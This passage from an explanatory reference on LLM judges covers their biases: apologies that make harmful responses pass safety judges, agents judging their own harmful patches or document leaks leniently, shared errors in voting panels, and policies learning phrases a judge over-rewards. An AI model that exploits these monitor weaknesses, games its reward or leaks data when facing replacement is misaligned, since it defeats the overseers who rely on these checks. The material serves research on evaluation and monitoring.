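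Such claims can enter a prompt without any intent to mislead. If software sends a revised answer back to the judge with its earlier score attached, the judge may stay close to that score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) separates the possible causes by comparing three prompts: one with no history, one that says the answer is a revision, and one that also gives the attempt number and the earlier score. A developer who wants an independent second opinion can avoid this risk by leaving out the earlier score.

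*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this deference arises because expert claims and majority opinions often accompany correct answers in training, which makes following them a useful shortcut. In one of its examples, a model correctly reasoned that a clock on a fast-moving spaceship appears to run slow. It then cited an "authoritative analysis" that recommended the other option, and switched its answer.

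### The wording of the rubric

Some of a judge's verdicts should change when a rubric's standard changes, but not when the same standard is reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests the two separately. When the rubric became more lenient, four judges changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of their verdicts, and at least 99.2% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. The study treats these changes as correct because they show that the judges applied the rubric's standard.

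The same rewording changed 32.0% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Even on clear cases, between 30% and 68% of verdicts changed. Two teams using different judges could adopt the same new rubric and see very different falls in their reported rates of unsafe behaviour, which makes their results hard to compare.

The order of items in a rubric may also affect a judge's scores. A judge might favour whichever score is listed first, even though a five-point scale means the same whether it runs from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes ten orderings for a five-point scale. When one prompt asks for several scores, it rotates the criteria in the same way.

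### The Judge Reliability Harness

A developer can run many of these tests on its own judge with the Judge Reliability Harness, RAND's open-source tool. It makes copies of graded examples with extra blank lines, extra spaces, indentation, a paraphrase, or longer or shorter wording, none of which should change the verdict. It also repeats some examples exactly and rewrites others so that the correct verdict reverses. A person can accept, edit or reject each copy before it goes to the judge.

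Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They used FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security and public safety), HarmBench (harmful content) and PERSUADE (school essays marked from 1 to 6). The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged across all four. The layout row averages the results for blank lines, spaces and indentation.

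| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (exact repeat) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer wording | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter wording | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting do more damage than changes in wording. The comparison with exact repeats supports this only on HarmBench, where layout changes lowered the score by about 13 points and paraphrasing didn't lower it at all. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score by about 26 points and layout changes by only 5. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected mark on only 37.5% of exact repeats, so formatting alone doesn't explain the low scores there. A judge also failed if its mark was even one point off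 the expected mark on that six-point scale.

The last row is the most worrying for safety work. On FORTRESS, the judges were right about only half of the responses that had been rewritten to reverse the correct verdict.

The harness also edits transcripts of AI agents. On 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 planted violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that had been edited to meet the rubric, and the other three wrongly flagged 1 each. These samples, like the ten examples from each of the other benchmarks, are too small to rank the four judges, but the results are a reason for developers to run the harness on their own judges with far more examples.

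### Apologies and other false signs of safety

A safety judge can mistake a harmful response for a refusal because it contains an apology. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of responses about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. One prompt asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The researchers added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response that supplied the tweets. The edited response was no safer, because it still contained the tweets.

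The judges first compared each response with an altered copy of itself and could call the pair a tie. When the copy was apologetic, GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in far more comparisons than it preferred the original, a margin of 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected, preferring the original by 2. Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

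The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, because real differences between the responses also influenced the verdict. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 13 with GPT-4o, which is still enough to change which of two similar models looks safer. The order of the responses had an even larger effect with some judges. It moved the win rate by 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second response.

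Verbose phrasing mattered much less. When a model rewrote responses at greater length without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Of the judges that showed a preference between a response and its longer copy, most chose the shorter one. Adding a fake source never significantly raised a response's win rate, and with some judges it lowered the rate by up to 8 points. Ending a response with an offer of further help made almost no difference.

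Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think apologies mislead judges because models usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so safe responses often contain apologies. Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal the mistake. If 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people very often just by looking for "I'm sorry". To detect this, a developer needs to test the judge on harmful responses that contain an apology and safe ones that don't.

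These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer bias benchmark doesn't test the effect of apologies, so it is unclear how much apologies still mislead newer judges. Using a carefully chosen panel of judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Telling a judge what a low score will cause

Judges may also become more lenient when their instructions mention what will happen to the model they are grading. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three open-weight judges the same 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. The other three said, respectively, that the model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

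The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe with the neutral instructions and 23.3% when told about deployment. All three judges became more lenient on subtly harmful responses under each of the three warnings, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The results for overtly harmful responses were less consistent, ranging from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 2.7.

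Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a learned tendency to avoid conflict. But the pattern doesn't fit a judge weighing the consequences. The researchers had expected the threat of permanent shutdown to produce the most leniency, and the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. Instead, shutdown affected judgments of the subtly harmful responses less than retraining did, and deployment produced the largest fall.

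A simpler explanation is that almost any extra sentence in the instructions would shift some verdicts. The study can't rule this out because none of its four conditions added an irrelevant sentence. Its count of 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 also includes comparisons with no change. All three warnings are compared with the same neutral baseline, so an unusually strict baseline run would make all three look lenient.

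A keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences in the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning. If the leniency is real, reading the judge's reasoning won't reveal it, but the omission would also be unsurprising if there were no leniency. A judge doesn't need to know the consequences to apply a rubric, so a developer loses nothing by leaving them out of the prompt.

### What reduces these biases

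The standard remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. This stops either model from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doubles the number of judgments needed and leaves many pairs undecided. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which uses this method, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%, which would leave Llama with usable verdicts on fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Swapping also doesn't remove other biases, since a judge that prefers attractive formatting will prefer it in both orders.

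The rubric experiments show that judges respond to a clearly stated standard, which helps when the original standard was vague. Telling a judge to ignore a bias is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried this on two-option multiple-choice questions, using prompts that falsely claimed most people had chosen the option that was in fact incorrect. The instruction raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 68.3% to 75.4%, but lowered that of the larger Qwen3-4B from 70.1% to 64.9%. On a separate validation set, with no misleading claim to ignore, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 66.2% to 40.9%.

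**Bias-aware training.** Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the worse answer had one of the misleading features, and rewarded it for choosing the better answer. Its error rate on their benchmark fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%. However, agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was lower with the examples (49.7%) than without them (53.4%).

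There is also reason to doubt that the trained judge ignores these features. It was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs but 72.1% of the originals, although the alterations were meant to make the task harder. For most of the biases, the misleading feature was always in the worse answer, both in training and in the test. The judge could therefore have learned to treat confident wording or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer, which would be the opposite bias.

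In Wang and colleagues' training, the claim about majority opinion supported the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, so that a model would gain nothing by always following or always opposing it. With this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy when the claim was false rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. When they trained it only on false claims, it became better at resisting them, but the share of its answers it kept when the claim was true fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

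Even the balanced training didn't protect against every bias. Accuracy rose only from 73.1% to 75.6% when an expert claim pointed to the wrong answer, and fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the correct option came second. The questions were also multiple-choice, which makes them easier to mark than an agent's transcript. *FairJudge* trained a judge on pairs that varied in order, length and format, and tested it against human preferences between written answers. The judge's agreement with people was 76.8% with that stage of training and 75.7% without it.

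## Can a model fairly judge itself or its relatives?

Developers often use the same model, or two models from the same family, to produce work and to judge it. This can distort verdicts in three ways. With self-preference, the judge rates its own text higher than it deserves. With self-attribution bias, it judges an action too leniently because the conversation presents the action as its own. With correlated errors, it misses a mistake because it would have made the same one. These problems need different remedies. For instance, hiding the author's name can't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer.

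### Does a judge prefer its own text?

The best-known claim that models favour their own text because they recognise it comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Using summaries of news articles, the paper reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and that models which recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more. If recognition does cause the preference, a monitor might recognise another copy's work and let it pass. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed instead that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own, so they could favour it without recognising it.

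A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 75% of comparisons, and independent graders find that answer better in 70%. The net bias is then only 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore focus on comparisons where the judge's own answer was worse, because any vote for itself there is a mistake.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't enough. A model tends to give inferior answers to questions it finds hard, and a judge that can't tell which answer is right may pick its own about half the time by chance. Their control keeps the question and the better answer but replaces the judge's answer with an inferior one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, its errors come from difficulty with the question rather than bias towards itself.

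They reran four earlier sets of experiments with this control, on 37,448 comparisons. The table shows some of the results. The second column shows the judge's average probability of voting for its own inferior answer, and the third shows how much higher that is than its probability of voting for another model's.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's | Cases |
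|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, news summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 points | 173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |

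The first two rows show a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, in which the effect reversed. Both GPT models voted for another model's inferior summary more often than for their own. Across the other experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but about half of the results remain statistically significant.

The 89.6% figure understates the bias that remains in some judges. It appears to be an average of percentage reductions, so a measured bias that falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Those cases offset the smaller reductions for judges such as Llama 3.3 70B, which kept over a third of its measured bias on the exam questions. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. Asking judges to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and generally increased it on the exam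 questions.

The control is also narrower than a developer might think. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong exam answers a 35.5% chance of winning, whether or not it was biased towards itself. That figure is a concern for anyone who needs the judge to be accurate, while the excess over the control is more relevant to whether it will favour one competitor over another.

### Newer measurements disagree about direction

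Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favor their own answers over equally good ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers, which 20 other models had given to 100 questions, on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

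Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated outside answer in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the outside answer in 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero.

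A judge that scores near zero may be inconsistent rather than fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1 points because it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the outside answer about as rarely. With so few consistent verdicts, it had no stable preference to measure.

Yang and colleagues' subtraction probably doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, as they intended. In the outside pairs, each answer is the designated one in turn, so tastes cancel out and the baseline mostly reflects how consistent the judge is. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. In the most biased models, the bias fell by an average of 31.5% when they had to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict.

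Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with an outside panel's rankings of the same answers. Models still favored their own answers after the study controlled for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was. Removing the rubric didn't weaken this self-preference. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding names would do little in this setting. The method assumes that the outside judges are right, but a model could sometimes detect a merit in its own answer that they missed.

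Safety tests don't always show self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, used three leading models as judges and also graded those models. It found no strong pattern of judges reporting lower failure rates for their own model families. Because the bias varies so much between judges and tasks, a developer can't infer one judge's self-preference from another's.

### Telling a judge who wrote the work

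Authorship labels can change a judge's scores even when the judge doesn't otherwise favor its own text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

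Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The gap shrank to 0.003 points after adjusting for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Judges could still prefer their own ordinary text because they respond to familiar wording, which the experiment deliberately removed.

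Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges gave their own selections an average score of 4.92 when these were labelled as their own and 4.50 when they were labelled as another model's. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

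Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found no such effect overall when they swapped product names. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rate plans for defending computer networks, with the names switched so that Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan labelled as Claude's. Over 108 cases, the average change from the anonymous rating was 0.0 on a six-level scale. ChatGPT rated the plan labelled with its own name 0.33 levels higher, but Gemini rated the plan labelled with its name 0.26 levels lower.

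The two experiments may have produced different results because they used different labels. "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas a product name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them. Labels did affect Malacaria and Zhang's judges. When the researchers called a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. But every plan in the name-swapping test came from a model other than the judge, so the test couldn't show whether a judge favours its own work when it recognises it.

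### Going easy on one's own actions

AI agents often check their own work before they act. For example, a coding agent may write a patch (a set of changes to a program) and then answer a question about whether it is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent judges the patch worse in this setting than when it sees the same patch in a new conversation.

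The study compared three formats. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The study also varied whether the action had really come from the judge, another model or a person.

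The coding experiments used software repair tasks from SWE-bench, which include tests of whether a patch works. Models wrote patches and rated their correctness. In a second version, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database commands from unchecked input. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, then asked the model to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it.

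For computer use, the researchers wrote 200 scenarios. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake technical support and malware warnings. The researchers also used an existing simulation in which an agent handling company email faces replacement and can leak confidential documents. The models rated the risk of each action from 0 to 10.

Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The judge therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the new conversation and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

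The effect on decisions could be larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

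The bias was largest on wrong and harmful actions. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the judge became worse at telling them apart. One reason may be that a working patch with an already high rating has little room to rise. Khullar and colleagues also suggest that producing an action commits the model to it, and that training a model to behave as a coherent agent encourages it to stand by what it has done. They leave the cause open. Lack of knowledge can't explain the result, because the same model rated the same patches accurately in a new conversation.

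Just telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings were typically within 0.5 points of one another on the ten-point scale, whatever the model was told about authorship. This roughly matches the small label effect that Chae and colleagues found. The large shifts came when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation. Letting models reason more before answering didn't consistently reduce the bias.

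A developer could easily miss this problem in testing. When models rated patches written by another model, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who tested a self-monitor on a fixed set of other models' code would conclude that it was nearly perfect, and could set its alert threshold accordingly. On harmful essays that they hadn't written, seven of ten models were harsher when the prompt presented the essay as their own.

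Developers may still want to use the follow-up format because reusing computation from the agent's conversation saves money. The remedy is to copy the action and its transcript into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges with models from 2024 and 2025, so it isn't clear how large the bias is in newer agents that work for hours.

### Self-audits and an outside judge

A developer might also use models' reports about themselves to decide which model is safest. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested this with 12 models. Each model received three facts about a person and carried out tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. It then marked the claims in its own response that the facts didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 independently judged 143,616 claims from the same responses. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a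 human annotator 95.0% of the time about whether a claim was unsupported.

The models' self-reported rates of unsupported claims put them in roughly the opposite order to the outside judge's rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its own claims unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge's figure for it was 48.7%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-reported share, 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates was −0.60, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

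Twelve models are too few to establish this firmly. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. Two older or smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, also account for much of the result. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.33. The judge was also not fully independent, because it comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of unsupported claims in the judge's ranking.

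Sun and colleagues think the models differ mainly in how strictly they apply the label "unsupported". If so, Qwen3-8B would be lenient with anyone's claims rather than favoring its own. The study can't separate these explanations because the models audited only their own responses. Either way, a developer shouldn't compare two models by their self-reported error rates.

Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. They separated a model's worse responses from its better ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83, and nine of the 12 models scored above 0.75. An agent's self-audit can therefore help reviewers decide which of its responses to check first.

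### Correlated errors

A judge from a different family can't recognise the work as its own, but it may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the one in three expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

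Two models from the same company matched more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard. When just one of the two models had accuracy one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 5.5 points. The strongest models therefore tend to share mistakes even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, used a different measure of similarity that also includes the probability each model gives each option. Kim and colleagues report that this paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

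Shared mistakes can inflate a score, as in this invented example. A judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 56 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 16 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or about 10. The judge accepts the 56 shared correct answers and the 10 shared mistakes, so it reports a score of 66 instead of 60.

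Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 76 that the judge also got right. The judge rejects the other 14 correct answers and accepts about 4 shared mistakes, so it reports a score of 80. If it gives a weaker model 66 when the true score is 60, the gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. But those judges used only their own answers, and a judge that reads a good explanation may correct its mistake.

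### Voting panels

Having several judges vote on each case can reduce errors, but how much depends on how often the judges are wrong on the same cases. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so the panel is wrong on 2.8%. If the judges always fail together, the panel is wrong on 10% of cases, the same as a single judge.

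The table also includes a scenario in between, where half of each judge's errors are on items that every judge gets wrong and the other half are independent.

| How the errors fall | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, no number of extra judges can bring the error rate below 5%.

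Judges on real panels make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

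This weakens the common practice of trusting a unanimous panel and sending only split votes to a person. The nine judges were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. A reviewer who accepted every unanimous verdict could therefore have been accepting mistakes up to 15% of the time. (The true share may be lower, because judges that are all wrong don't necessarily choose the same wrong label.)

Mixing model families helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. It also showed that a panel can make a comparison between two models look too certain. When the researchers treated every judge's vote as separate evidence, 79% of simulated 100-pair comparisons gave a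 statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

A panel can average out the quirks of individual judges, including self-preference if most members aren't related to the model they grade, but not the mistakes its members share. The same limit applies when developers use an ensemble of judges as a reward. Choosing a judge from another developer removes the most direct form of self-preference but leaves most of the shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and graded model against cases with known answers, because a judge's error rate may differ from one model to another.

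## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores?

When a judge supplies the reward, a mistake it makes repeatedly can become part of the policy model's behavior. Some kinds of mistake mostly slow training, while others grow as training continues, and developers can't use the judge's overall error rate to predict which will happen.

### The training loop

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it in four steps:

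1. The policy model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

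Suppose the model writes eight answers and the judge passes three, scoring each pass 1 and each fail 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.29 and each fail about −0.77. If one of the three passes is a wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as the two right ones. If the judge passes all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

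The loop runs over thousands of prompts. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much the model can change to raise its reward. The penalty doesn't distinguish real improvements from changes that exploit the judge's mistakes, so it limits both.

### Where the reward comes from

The older approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. A standard formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

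A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model that rewards length can fit the labels nearly as well as one that rewards quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences, and that collecting more preferences doesn't settle which function is right. Reward models usually start out as pretrained language models, so pretraining may determine what they reward where the labels don't. Two developers could use identical labels with different starting models and get reward models that favor different values on topics the labels never covered.

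With AI feedback, a judge makes the comparisons instead of people, as in Anthropic's 2022 work on training a harmless assistant. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will average out many of the judge's random errors, but it will learn the consistent ones because they are patterns in the data.

In rubric-based reward, the judge usually scores each answer directly during training, without a separate reward model. In the version that Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested in *Judging the Judges*, every question has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge reads the whole list and returns one rating, which software rescales to a number between 0 and 1. Rubric-based reward lets developers train models on medical advice and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

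The rubric can also cause errors. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics that a language model wrote when simply asked for criteria. Most contained at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, from about 95.7%, so many of the criteria were redundant. Such redundancy may be harmless when a judge only has to pick the better of two answers. In training, three differently worded criteria for thoroughness could give a long answer credit three times.

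### Why noise and bias have different effects

Take a judge that gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let *c* be the share of the model's answers that are correct. The true-pass rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it passes. (Studies of training usually call a false pass a "false positive", because a pass is the positive result.) The average reward is

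*t·c* + *f·*(1 − *c*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)·*c*.

The judge in the first table of this reference flagged 90% of bad cases and 5% of acceptable ones, so *f* is 0.10, *t* is 0.95 and the bracket is 0.85. If the policy model improves from 40% correct to 50%, its average reward rises from 0.44 to 0.525. That is a rise of 0.085, compared with 0.10 under a perfect judge. The *f* at the front doesn't affect what the model learns, because the training loop subtracts the group average. If this judge's errors fall evenly on all answers, they therefore weaken the training signal by 15%, but the signal still favours correct answers.

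The signal disappears when the bracket reaches zero, because the judge then passes right and wrong answers equally often. Below zero, the judge passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

Suppose the same judge has a bias. It still passes 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but 80% of those that open with a certain phrase. Only 2% of answers use the phrase at first, so the overall false-pass rate is 11.4%, and a developer checking the judge would see almost nothing unusual. If the model learns to use the phrase every time, its average reward rises from about 0.44 to 0.86 while its accuracy stays at 40%. It would have to get 89% of its answers right to earn 0.86 without the phrase.

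The bias also makes further progress harder. Once every answer opens with the phrase, the bracket is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, so the reward for being correct is less than a fifth of what it was.

In general, a judge's bias for or against some feature of an answer adds a term to the average reward that depends on how often the feature appears. Training pushes the model to increase both this term and correctness, and the model increases whichever is easier to change. Random errors add no such term because the model can't learn to cause errors in its favor.

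### Selecting the best of 16

The same thing happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose the judge's score is

score = quality + 0.5 × style,

where quality and style are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score's variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 1.97.

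Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the score's variance, and the winner's expected quality is 80% of its score, or about 1.58. Its expected style is 0.5/1.25, or 40%, of its score, or about 0.79. A judge that ignored style would have picked a winner with an expected quality of about 1.77 and an expected style of 0. The bias lowers the winner's expected quality by about 0.19 and raises its expected style by about 0.79.

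If the 0.5 × style term were random noise of the same size, the winner's quality would still be 1.58, so a developer who looked only at quality in this example couldn't tell noise from bias. But bias would affect the style of the selected answers, and noise would not. The effect on style would compound if the developer trained the next model on those answers.

Quality never falls in this example, however strong the selection. But the net benefit to the reader can fall if the favoured feature does harm in large amounts. Suppose more selection raises quality and style in the same two-to-one ratio as before, and style reduces the reader's benefit by an amount equal to its square. When quality has risen by 2 and style by 1, the net benefit is 2 − 1² = 1. When quality has risen by 4 and style by 2, the net benefit is 4 − 2² = 0, although the judge's score has doubled from 2.5 to 5.

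Reward over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a judge's scores after the answers have started to get worse. The best-known measurement of it is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The study trained smaller reward models on the large model's verdicts, then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A developer who can see only the training reward cannot tell when the answers start to get worse.

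### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the pass/fail formula by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and corrupting the test results at chosen rates. The model improved when the bracket was positive and got worse when it was negative, as the formula predicts. Their theory also predicts that training with any positive bracket will reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but more slowly.

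Real training runs end before they reach the eventual outcome. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports the results of Rad and colleagues' runs with the bracket at 0.3. The model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% for a clean grader. False passes did more damage, even though the formula treats the two kinds of error alike.

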